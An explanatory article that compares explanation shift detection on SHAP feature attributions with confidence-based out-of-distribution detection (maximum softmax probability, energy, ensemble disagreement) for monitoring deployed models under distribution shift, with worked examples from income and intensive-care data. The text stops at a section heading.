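# Explanation shift detection versus confidence-based out-of-distribution detection

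## What do the two kinds of detector measure, and what makes a shift harmful?

A distribution shift is a difference in distribution between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Under such a shift, the accuracy measured before release may no longer hold. Operators can check this directly by comparing predictions with correct answers (labels), but labels tend to arrive late, and some never arrive. So operators also run automated detectors that need only the model and the new inputs.

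Confidence-based out-of-distribution (OOD) detection measures the model's confidence in its prediction for each input, usually with one of three scores. These are the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability a classifier gives its top class; the energy score, a single number that combines all of the classifier's raw outputs; and the disagreement within a deep ensemble, a set of separately trained networks, which indicates uncertainty. Explanation shift detection automatically compares the distribution of feature attributions on reference data with their distribution on new data. Each attribution is a list of numbers giving every input feature's contribution to one prediction. An operator choosing between the two methods wants to know whether attributions catch damaging shifts that confidence scores miss.

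### An income model changes state

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used a mandatory US household survey to build a task in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from ten features, such as age, education, occupation and hours worked. They provide separate data for each state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) trained a model for this task on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from other states and Puerto Rico.

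A lender that uses a credit model in a new region is in much the same position, but waits longer for labels. It learns the outcome of a loan only when the repayment period ends. Even then, as Mougan Navarro (2025) points out in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, it learns outcomes only for the applicants who got a loan, so the late labels are also a skewed sample.

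X denotes the features, Y the true answer and f the trained model, which stays fixed. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of X and Y differs in the new data. Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the new state has more farm workers and fewer programmers, but a farm worker of a given age and schooling is as likely to earn more than $50,000 as one in California. Under *concept shift*, P(Y | X) changes, so that, for example, a person with the same answers on the form now earns less. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) notes that Puerto Rico differs substantially from California in its economy, job market and cost of living, which makes it an obvious candidate for concept shift. *Prediction shift* is a change in the distribution of f(X), for example from 40% predicted high earners to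 25%, and an operator can measure it without labels.

Mougan and colleagues define "covariate shift" more narrowly than most researchers do, using it only for changes in the joint distribution of the features that changes in the distributions of individual features cannot explain.

Real shifts are rarely of only one type. On this same income task, *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats the move from New York to South Dakota as both covariate and concept shift. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) finds that shifts between places and between years satisfy the textbook assumptions only approximately. The effect on accuracy is also hard to predict. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in others, accuracy could rise or fall.

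### Feature attributions and the Shapley value

MSP reduces a prediction to one number. An attribution keeps one number per feature, and the usual way to compute them is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In machine learning the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction; SHAP is the standard software. The idea is to reveal a person's features to the model one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected output. Since that change depends on which features came earlier, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For feature j out of p features,

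S(j) = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out j. The term v(T) is the model's expected output when the features in T take this person's values and the others vary as they do in a reference sample, the background data. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before j.

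Two features are enough to see it work. Suppose a model gives these probabilities of a high income:

| | Part-time | Full-time |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Degree | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Suppose also that a quarter of the background data falls in each cell. The average output, called the base value, is then 0.35. The model predicts 0.80 for a full-time graduate. If we know only that the person has a degree, the expected output is the average of 0.20 and 0.80, which is 0.50. If we know only that they work full-time, it is 0.55. The degree adds 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 if it comes first and 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. The full-time job adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

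The two attributions sum to 0.45, which is the prediction minus the base value. This property, called *efficiency*, holds for any number of features. The attributions also depend heavily on the background data. If the background contained only full-time graduates, both attributions for the same person would be zero.

The other property needed later is *uninformativeness*, which means that a feature the model ignores gets an attribution of zero. If the form also asked for birthplace but the model ignored it, revealing birthplace would never change the expected output. Its Shapley value would therefore stay at zero even if every applicant now came from somewhere new.

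As Mougan Navarro explains, a feature the model never uses is guaranteed an attribution of zero only with *interventional* Shapley values, which fill in the unrevealed features from the background data without regard to the revealed ones. *Observational* Shapley values fill them in conditionally on the revealed ones, so an unused feature can get a nonzero attribution if it is correlated with a feature the model uses. For example, if the model is f(x) = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal variables with correlation 0.5, an input with x₂ = 1 gets an observational attribution of 0.25 on x₂. SHAP offers both variants for decision trees. For a linear model, the interventional value is the feature's coefficient times its difference from the mean, and the observational value agrees with it only when the features are independent.

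### Scoring one input and testing a batch

The literature often conflates two tasks. A detector can score a single input to decide whether to trust the model's prediction for it, or test a batch of inputs to decide whether the stream of applicants has changed.

OOD detection normally means judging one input at a time, whereas explanation shift detectors test batches. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim of OOD detection as classifying familiar inputs correctly while picking out those so different in meaning that the model should make no prediction. It lists MSP and energy among the decision scores.

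A method that detects individual abnormal inputs well may not detect a shift in the batch, and vice versa. If one application in a thousand comes from a corrupted file, a per-input score may catch every one of them, while a batch test may miss them because the batch as a whole barely changes. If every applicant is two years older than last year's, no single form looks odd, but a batch test on enough forms will find the difference. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of batch tests on images, states that its method cannot decide whether any given sample is out of distribution. It also found shifts hard to detect when only 10% of the batch was abnormal, and suggested outlier detection for such cases.

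A fair comparison requires both kinds of detector to do the same task, which here is detecting a shift in a batch of data. A confidence-based detector can do this by comparing the average score over the new batch with the reference average. But the average doesn't change if half the scores rise by 0.1 and half fall by 0.1, so it is safer to compare the whole distribution of scores. Rabanser and colleagues did something similar when they tested each of a classifier's softmax outputs for change. Their test detected simulated shifts in 19% of cases with 10 new images and 79% with 10,000, and it did better than tests on raw pixels at every batch size. Batch tests like this need a fair amount of data to be useful.

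Explanation shift detection can also be adapted to score single inputs by their attribution vectors. The score can be the vector's distance from the reference attributions, or the output of a classifier trained to separate old vectors from new. Rabanser and colleagues rank individual images with such a classifier, but train it on the images themselves. The classifier needs a batch of new data to learn from, whereas MSP can score the first input.

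### Tests and measures

A two-sample test calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. A small p-value counts as evidence of shift. For a single quantity, such as age or MSP, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap between the two samples' cumulative distribution curves. With many columns of data, an analyst can run the test once per column and use a stricter p-value threshold to account for the number of tests.

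A *classifier two-sample test* tests all the columns at once. The analyst labels the reference rows 0 and the new rows 1, trains a classifier on some of the combined rows, and checks how well it separates the rest. The usual measure is the *detector AUC*, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly drawn new row a higher score than a randomly drawn reference row. A value of 0.5 means the classifier found no difference, and 1 means perfect separation. The rows can hold raw inputs, predictions or attributions, so the same test can compare all three as signals.

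Researchers evaluate single-input scores on a benchmark where they know which inputs are OOD. *AUROC* is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more abnormal score than a random ordinary one. *FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better. At an FPR95 of 30%, the detector accepts 30% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones.

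AUC also measures how well the monitored model does its own task, and Mougan and colleagues use it in both senses in their experiment on the states. An AUC of 0.8 is respectable for an income model, but for a detector it means that the new data differ markedly from the old.

### When a shift does harm

None of these measures refers to the model's mistakes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that the distinction which matters for an alarm is between harmful and benign shifts, whatever type they belong to. Let R be the model's expected loss, which for a plain classifier can be its error rate. A shift is harmful if

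R(new) − R(reference) > ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the operator fixes in advance. Any shift that leaves the error within the tolerance is benign, and so is one that lowers it.

Two shifts can have the same statistical size even though one is harmful and the other is not. Suppose the income model errs on 10% of office staff, 10% of teachers and 40% of the self-employed, and that these rates stay the same when the mix of occupations changes.

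| | Office staff | Teachers | Self-employed | Overall error | Best detector AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 40% | 30% | 30% | 19% | – |
| More teachers | 20% | 50% | 30% | 19% | 0.63 |
| More self-employed | 20% | 30% | 50% | 25% | 0.63 |

In both new populations, a fifth of the people have moved out of office work, into teaching in one and self-employment in the other. A classifier that uses only occupation can reach a detector AUC of at most 0.63 in either case. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the shift towards self-employment is harmful.

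Concept shift can do the same damage without any change in the inputs. If the reference mix stays the same but earnings among the self-employed change so that the model now errs on 60% of them, the overall error is again 25%. The detector AUC on the inputs is 0.5, and the model's outputs and attributions are also unchanged, because the model and its inputs are the same.

Whether a shift counts as harmful depends on both the tolerance and the time window. At a tolerance of 7 points, every shift in this example is benign. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of threshold to the running average of the loss since deployment, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do when the data keep drifting. Eleven months at 19% error followed by one at 25% average 19.5%, which is well within a 5-point tolerance.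 An operator who judged the twelfth month alone would call the shift harmful.

A large shift can be harmless. In one example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, two classes form round clusters with centers four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class drops from 70% to 30%. A straight boundary halfway between the centers misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so its overall error stays the same when the shares change.

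Rabanser and colleagues found the same contrast in real images. They split photographs of 100 objects by viewing angle, using one half of the circle as reference and the other as new data. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. When they rotated, moved and enlarged handwritten digits, the tests again detected a shift, and this time accuracy fell. The tests also found a shift between the official training and test sets of the digit collection, where the sixes lean slightly differently. That shift was harmless, although its p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A tiny p-value shows that a difference is real but doesn't show whether it reduces accuracy.

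Calculating harm requires the true labels, which neither kind of detector has when it raises an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas wait for labels, which may arrive late or for only some of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues need only a small labelled sample, which they use to correct labels predicted by another model. They point out that monitoring without any labels can guarantee its false-alarm rate only by making assumptions about the model's calibration (for example, that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time), and that such assumptions are hard to validate.

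In the occupation example, suppose the model were 90% confident about office staff and teachers but only 60% confident about the self-employed. Average confidence would stay at 81% in the benign shift and drop to 75% in the harmful one. If the model were instead 90% confident about everybody, the average would be 90% in both shifts, and a confidence monitor would flag neither.

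## How do confidence-based detectors work, and which shifts do they miss?

A confidence-based detector can identify a shift only if the shift changes the model's confidence. But neural networks often stay confident on inputs unlike any in their training data, and some become more confident as inputs get further from that data.

### Three scores from the same logits

A classifier first computes one number per class, called a *logit*, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the K logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities that sum to 1:

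p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_i).

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class for a given input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a baseline for finding a classifier's mistakes and inputs from a different distribution. It requires no retraining. An operator runs the model on ordinary held-out data, picks the threshold that the MSP exceeds for 95% of those inputs, and flags every new input whose MSP falls below it.

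Suppose an income model classifies people as high, middle or low income, and its logits for one person are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is therefore 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.84.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP ranked inputs well even though its absolute values were misleading. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, MSP separated ordinary test photos from pictures of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. But a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. MSP did worse on unfamiliar inputs that resembled the training data. For a program trained to label parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blog posts, where average confidence was 93%.

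The energy score uses the same sum of exponentials but skips the division. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_i).

For the person above, the energy is −log 64.7 = −4.17. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector flags inputs whose energy is too high. A simple identity links the two scores:

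log MSP = energy + largest logit.

Here, −4.17 + 4 = −0.17, which is the logarithm of 0.84.

A second person has logits 1, −1 and −2, each three lower than the first person's. MSP is still 0.84 because it depends only on the gaps between the logits, which are the same, but the energy rises to −1.17. Liu and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits is informative, because familiar inputs tend to have both a higher largest logit and a lower energy. The logarithm of MSP is the sum of these two quantities, so much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs cancels out.

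They illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its softmax confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photo and 0.99 for a photo of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. By the identity, the largest logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, a difference that barely shows in the MSP.

Across six collections of unfamiliar images, energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections. So energy's advantage in these 2020 experiments was much larger at the single threshold used for FPR95 than across all thresholds.

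The energy score also has a theoretical weakness. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes the energy but not the loss. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and assign different energies. The loss doesn't force the level of the logits to be informative, though it may be in practice.

For a yes-or-no model with a single logit, which is common for credit and income data, energy adds no information beyond the predicted probability. Such a model is equivalent to a two-class softmax with one logit fixed at zero, so the energy equals log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "yes". On income data, where "yes" means a high income, a detector that flagged high energy would flag the people whom the model confidently classes as low earners.

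A deep ensemble needs several networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its averaged prediction has an MSP of its own, but the ensemble also provides a measure of disagreement based on entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

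disagreement = H(average p) − average H(p).

Suppose a second network gives the first person logits of 2, 4 and 1, so it predicts a middle income. The two networks' probabilities are (0.84, 0.11, 0.04) and (0.11, 0.84, 0.04), and each set has an entropy of 0.524. Their average is (0.48, 0.48, 0.04), with an entropy of 0.838. Disagreement is the difference between these entropies, 0.314. The averaged prediction has an MSP of 0.48, compared with 0.84 for each network alone.

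If both networks instead gave every class a third of the probability, they would be as uncertain as possible but their disagreement would be zero. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and would remain however much data the networks had. They use disagreement to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right given limited data.

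### Why confidence grows far from the data

Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks make predictions with almost 100% confidence on inputs far enough from the training data.

A ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant as long as the same units are active. It has finitely many units, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own linear function and constant. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't return to it. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it therefore crosses finitely many borders and then stays in one region.

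In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie exactly, one logit becomes the largest and its lead keeps growing. The softmax function exponentiates that lead. In a two-class model where the lead starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence is 88% after 4 units, 99.3% after 10 and 99.995% after 20. Hein and colleagues show that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction if no two classes have identical weights in the region.

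Temperature scaling, a common way to make a network less confident, divides all its logits by a constant. That doesn't solve this problem, because dividing the logits by ten only means that an input has to be about ten times as far away to reach the same confidence.

The energy score can fail in the same way. When one logit is much larger than the rest, energy is roughly the negative of that logit. If that logit keeps rising, the energy keeps falling, and eventually the strange input scores as more familiar than any of the training data.

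Some classifiers behave differently. Hein and colleagues also analyze radial basis function networks, whose units respond less as an input moves away from the training examples. Far from the data, their logits all approach zero, so every class gets about the same probability. In decision-tree models, which are common for tabular data, increasing a feature beyond its last threshold in the trees doesn't change the output. A person recorded as working 4,000 hours a week would get the same confidence as an otherwise identical person just past the last threshold for hours.

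One remedy is to train networks to give every class equal probability on noise images. Hein and colleagues found that this lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated tasks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose probability dominates far from the training data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes there.

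Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Tabular data often has no such limits. For example, a typing error can add two zeros to a number, or a new measuring device can report in different units.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested this kind of corruption on intensive-care records, using models that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. In each trial, they multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. With a good uncertainty score, the AUROC for detecting the corrupted records should rise as the factor grows, but for most models it fell to far below 0.5. The models tended to be more confident about the corrupted records than about the real ones.

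An AUROC far below 0.5 is bad for scoring single patients, but a batch monitor could still detect the shift. A sudden rise in confidence changes the distribution of confidence, so a monitor that compares the whole distribution with its reference could raise an alarm. A monitor that checks only for a fall in average confidence would miss the rise.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Most shifts are less extreme than a thousandfold increase in input values. A network can also be overconfident about inputs close to its training data, because it has learned only what it needed to tell the known classes apart.

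Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats in the network's last hidden layer, which makes sense because the network never had to distinguish the two. A detector that measured distance in this layer had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

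MSP and energy can't recover the missing information, because the network calculates its logits from that same layer. If an image of a dog and an image of a cat produce the same numbers in that layer, they get the same logits and therefore the same MSP and energy.

To estimate how much this matters for larger networks, Li and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier to separate the last-layer features of ImageNet photos from those of photos from unfamiliar classes. The classifier had an unfair advantage because it learned from labelled examples of the kind of images it had to detect. Even so, with the largest network they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a difficult collection was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, but it is a limit for linear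 classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might find differences they miss.

Confidence-based detectors can also wrongly flag inputs from the training distribution. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, so more than one label could be correct and the network's confidence can reasonably be low. When Li and colleagues compared these ambiguous photos with photos from unfamiliar classes, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores measure uncertainty about which label is right, not about whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

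Across 14 ImageNet models, scores based on logits had an average FPR95 of over 60%, so the detectors accepted most of the unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found similarly high error rates in text, using a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own data, but detectors based on its uncertainty accepted more than 90% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

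### Ensembles under growing shift

An obvious response to an overconfident network is to train several and check whether they agree. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, comparing ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several other methods. They distorted images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also used text and a tabular dataset of 37 million online advertising examples, where the task was to predict clicks. They simulated shift in the ad data by randomly replacing the values of categorical features.

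Accuracy fell as the shift grew, and every method's uncertainty estimates became less reliable. Ensembles did best on most measures, and their lead generally widened with the shift. Extra parameters don't seem to explain this lead, because doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help under moderate or severe shift. An ensemble of only five networks gave most of the benefit.

Temperature scaling made confidence match accuracy on the usual test set, but the match broke down as the shift grew. On the shifted ad data, it gave worse probabilities than the unscaled network. When more than 60% of the categorical values were randomized, dropout, which averages predictions made with random units switched off, gave better probabilities than ensembles.

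Ulmer and Cinà (2020) explain in *Know Your Limits* why even ensembles can miss unusual inputs. They extend Hein and colleagues' argument to ensembles and to cases where only one feature grows. Each ReLU network in an ensemble has its own linear regions, but as the feature grows, each network eventually reaches a final region where its prediction approaches a constant. The averaged prediction therefore approaches a constant too, as do its MSP, its entropy and the networks' disagreement.

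Disagreement can still be high. Suppose five networks each predict one class with certainty. If all five predict "high income", disagreement is zero. If three predict "high" and two predict "low", it is 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. The result depends on how differently the networks happen to extrapolate, and ordinary training doesn't make them differ where there are no data.

An *anchored ensemble* is trained to be more diverse by keeping each network's weights close to a different random starting point. Ulmer and Cinà found that, on a simple two-dimensional dataset, the large areas of constant uncertainty were less apparent in an anchored ensemble than in an ordinary one. Anchored ensembles also did comparatively well on the corrupted intensive-care records, although they were slightly worse at predicting deaths.

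Ulmer and Cinà's theorem covers numerical features that can grow indefinitely, so it doesn't apply to categorical features such as occupation. It also requires the growing feature to affect every logit in the final region. Ulmer and Cinà expect this to hold in most cases, but it fails when a border between predicted classes runs parallel to the direction of growth.

Li and colleagues object more generally to using disagreement. A model's epistemic uncertainty shrinks as it gets more training data, and would disappear with unlimited data. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't be the same thing as being out of distribution. They demonstrated this by training a Bayesian final layer, which represents uncertainty about its own weights, to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks. It got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they gave it more training data.

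The objection is more convincing for a single layer like this than for a deep ensemble. Deep networks with very different weights can agree on all the training data and still disagree elsewhere, so more data may not remove all their disagreement. Whether enough disagreement remains on the inputs that matter has to be tested.

### Tests on intensive-care patients

Ulmer and colleagues' other experiments are closer to the shifts that a hospital or lender would meet. They used two datasets, one of 21,139 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital and one of 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. Each stay had 588 features, which summarized 14 measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure over the first 48 hours.

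Researchers removed one group of patients from the training data at a time, choosing groups by age, ethnicity, gender, type of admission or diagnosis. They then checked whether the models were less certain about the missing group than about other patients. Only newborns stood out clearly. For the other groups, maximum softmax probability (MSP), entropy and ensembles were unreliable, and most results were close to chance.

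The uncertainty scores were barely better than guessing at identifying emergency admissions, and the models were also worse at predicting which of these patients would die, with an AUC of 0.71–0.74 compared with about 0.85 for most models on the full test set. A hospital that began admitting emergency patients would get worse predictions, with little or no drop in confidence to warn it.

Ulmer and colleagues trained models on either Boston or national patient records and tested them on the other set. The two sets barely overlapped when plotted together, yet most of the uncertainty scores failed to separate them. A few methods did better when trained on the Boston data, but not when trained on the national data. The shift was large but benign, since the models predicted deaths about as well on the new data as on the old.

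Simple models of the inputs alone did better on this last test. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error indicates an unusual record. The inputs therefore contained evidence of the shift, but the classifiers' confidence did not reflect it. However, the autoencoder also performed poorly on many of the patient groups, perhaps because those patients were scattered among the others.

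These results are for single patients, and a batch monitor can do better with the same scores. An AUROC of 0.55 is too low to support a decision about one patient. But with 1,000 reference patients and 1,000 new ones, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.013 when there is no shift, so a batch test would easily distinguish 0.55 from the expected 0.5. The experiments used neural networks and logistic regression, so they don't show how tree models would perform.

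### Should a detector flag inputs that the model gets right?

Research on OOD detection has mostly focused on images, and on classes the model has never learned. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. No method was best on every dataset. Detection was often much harder on the sets of unfamiliar images labeled "near" than on those labeled "far".

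Its formal definition counts a new distribution as OOD only if it lies almost entirely where the training distribution has almost no data. Income records from Puerto Rico wouldn't count as OOD relative to California's, since both places have 40-year-old teachers who work full-time and earn similar amounts. But a change in the mix of such people can be harmful.

The benchmark also includes "full-spectrum" tests, in which some of the ordinary images come from a different source or have been altered. The detector should still accept these images, since a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog. All the current methods had difficulty with this. An operator worried about covariate shift can learn little from good results on this benchmark, because a detector does better on it by ignoring such shift.

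Li and colleagues think the problem goes beyond the choice of benchmark, because a classifier trained only on known classes can't be expected to recognize unknown ones, whichever score is used. They also found that the usual remedies have drawbacks. *Outlier exposure*, which trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images, improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. Another remedy is to add a class for everything unfamiliar. When they trained this class on cups and skyscrapers, it worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice.

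A confident prediction on a shifted input is a failure if the aim is to detect the shift, but not if the aim is to catch errors and the prediction is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection as a separate task, and MSP distinguished correct from incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.93. By this standard, missing the change of hospital dataset was not a failure, since the models' predictions remained about as good as before.

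Li and colleagues partly agree, pointing out that many users would rather have a model that works on images from a new hospital than a detector that rejects them. Engineers design networks so that irrelevant changes don't affect their predictions, so it would be odd to rely on those predictions to detect the changes. Some of the errors that Li and colleagues count against confidence scores may therefore be harmless. For example, SNLI, one of their two unfamiliar text datasets, uses the same three labels as the training data, so a confident prediction on it can be correct.

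If a batch contains more ambiguous inputs than usual, such as photos with several objects, average confidence will fall even though every photo is of a familiar kind. If the aim is OOD detection, flagging this batch is a false alarm, but an operator would still want to know about it because the model will probably make more mistakes.

This defense doesn't cover new classes, because a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks can't classify a dog correctly. In income prediction, new classes can't appear, because everyone either earns more than $50,000 or doesn't. Ulmer and colleagues make the same point about predicting death and survival. For such models, the defense depends on whether confidence falls when accuracy does. The AUROC of 0.93 came from ordinary test data, and Ovadia and colleagues found that confidence became a less reliable guide to accuracy as the shift grew. For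 emergency patients in intensive care, the models' predictions got worse, but their confidence barely reflected this.

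## How does an explanation shift detector work?

Mougan and colleagues' explanation shift detector is a classifier two-sample test on feature attributions. They designed it for tabular data, where the best models are often gradient-boosted decision trees, which sum the outputs of many small trees.

### The procedure

1. Train the model f on the training data, then leave it fixed.
2. Compute an attribution vector for every row of a held-out reference sample and every row of the new data.
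3. Label the reference vectors 0 and the new vectors 1.
4. Train a second classifier, the detector, to predict these labels from half of the vectors.
5. Compute the detector AUC on the other half.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times with pairs of samples that both come from the reference data. Raise an alarm if the AUC from step 5 is higher than nearly all of these.
7. After an alarm, inspect the detector's coefficients to find the features whose attributions changed.

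The reference sample must contain only rows that the model did not train on. A model usually fits its training rows more closely than new ones, so attributions could differ between the two even if both came from the same population.

The small income model from earlier, with two features and four kinds of applicant, can serve as an example. The background data contains equal numbers of each kind. Suppose the reference sample does too, but education and working hours are correlated in the new data.

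| | Attribution to education | Attribution to hours | Share of reference data | Share of new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, full-time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 25% | 40% |
| Degree, part-time | 0.10 | −0.25 | 25% | 10% |
| No degree, full-time | −0.20 | 0.15 | 25% | 10% |
| No degree, part-time | −0.10 | −0.15 | 25% | 40% |

Half the applicants have degrees and half work full-time in both samples, so tests on each feature separately detect no shift. A decision tree trained on the attributions can learn that the first and last kinds of applicant are more common in the new data, which gives a detector AUC of 0.65. With 1,000 applicants in each sample, half of them held out, the AUC would exceed 0.53 by chance only about one time in twenty, so the detector would raise an alarm. A tree trained on the raw features or on the predictions would do equally well here, because the model gives each kind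 of applicant a different prediction.

A full-time graduate has the same attributions in both samples, because the model and the background data are fixed. Only the mix of applicants changes. Basu's talk on monitoring SHAP values in production, *Right Predictions, Wrong Reasons*, describes models that silently change the reasoning behind their predictions. Retraining can cause this, but an explanation shift in a fixed model means only that the model is handling a different mix of cases.

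For step 6, Mougan and colleagues compare the AUC for each new state with the AUC for held-out Californian data. They set no numerical cutoff, so an operator must choose one, such as the 95th percentile of the AUCs from unchanged data. To compare the detector's coefficients, they draw 1,000 resamples from California and 1,000 from other states. The sampling fraction is 63.2%, roughly the share of distinct rows in an ordinary bootstrap sample, which draws as many rows as the original data has, with replacement.

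The resamples used to set the cutoff should be the same size as the real batches, because small batches produce more extreme AUCs by chance. They should also be split so that no row has copies in both the half that trains the detector and the half that tests it, since a flexible detector could memorize the row and its label.

An alternative is a permutation test, in which the operator shuffles the labels of the held-out vectors many times and records how often the shuffled AUC is at least as high as the real one. The *Components* page of AutoGluon, a machine learning library, describes a classifier two-sample test on raw inputs that reports a permutation p-value.

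Mougan and colleagues also released skshift, a Python library for their method. According to its documentation, users should expect changed predictions if the AUC is above 0.5. That is too strong, because chance alone puts the AUC above 0.5 about half the time, and attributions can shift without any change in the distribution of predictions. The documentation's worked example, which has an AUC of 0.742, also tests the detector on reference rows it trained on. This probably matters little for the logistic regression in the example, but it could inflate the AUC of a more flexible detector.

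### A shifted feature that the model ignores

The clearest advantage of attributions over raw inputs is that they are unaffected by features the model doesn't use. In one of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the correct answer Y equals X₁ and is unrelated to X₂. Both features are standard normal in the training data. The optimal model is f(x) = x₁, which doesn't use X₂.

Suppose the mean of X₂ rises from 0 to 1 in the new data. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on X₂ finds a gap of 0.38 between the two cumulative curves, and the best possible classifier on the inputs has an AUC of 0.76. With a reasonable number of rows, either test would detect the shift, although the model is as accurate as before. The attributions are x₁ and 0 for every row in both samples, so the explanation shift detector has an AUC of 0.5.

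Mougan and colleagues simulated a similar case with XGBoost, an implementation of gradient-boosted trees. The target was the product of two features plus noise, and a third feature was unrelated to it. When they added 1 to the third feature in the test data, using samples of 50,000 rows, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected a change in that feature but not in the attributions or the predictions. So monitoring attributions avoids a false alarm that monitoring inputs would raise, but monitoring only the model's outputs avoids it too.

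The advantage depends on the model ignoring the feature completely. Suppose training noise leaves the model with a tiny weight on X₂, so that f(x) = x₁ + 0.01x₂. The attribution to X₂ is then 0.01x₂, and its mean rises by 0.01. This barely affects any prediction, but the standard deviation of the attribution is also only 0.01. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is therefore 0.38, the same as for the raw feature.

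A tree detector has the same problem because rescaling a column does not change how well a tree can split it. Logistic regression in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, penalizes large coefficients by default, so a column with such small values would have little effect unless someone standardized the attributions first. Mougan and colleagues used the default settings, which gives their usual detector some protection against this kind of false alarm.

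### Earlier monitors used plots and rankings

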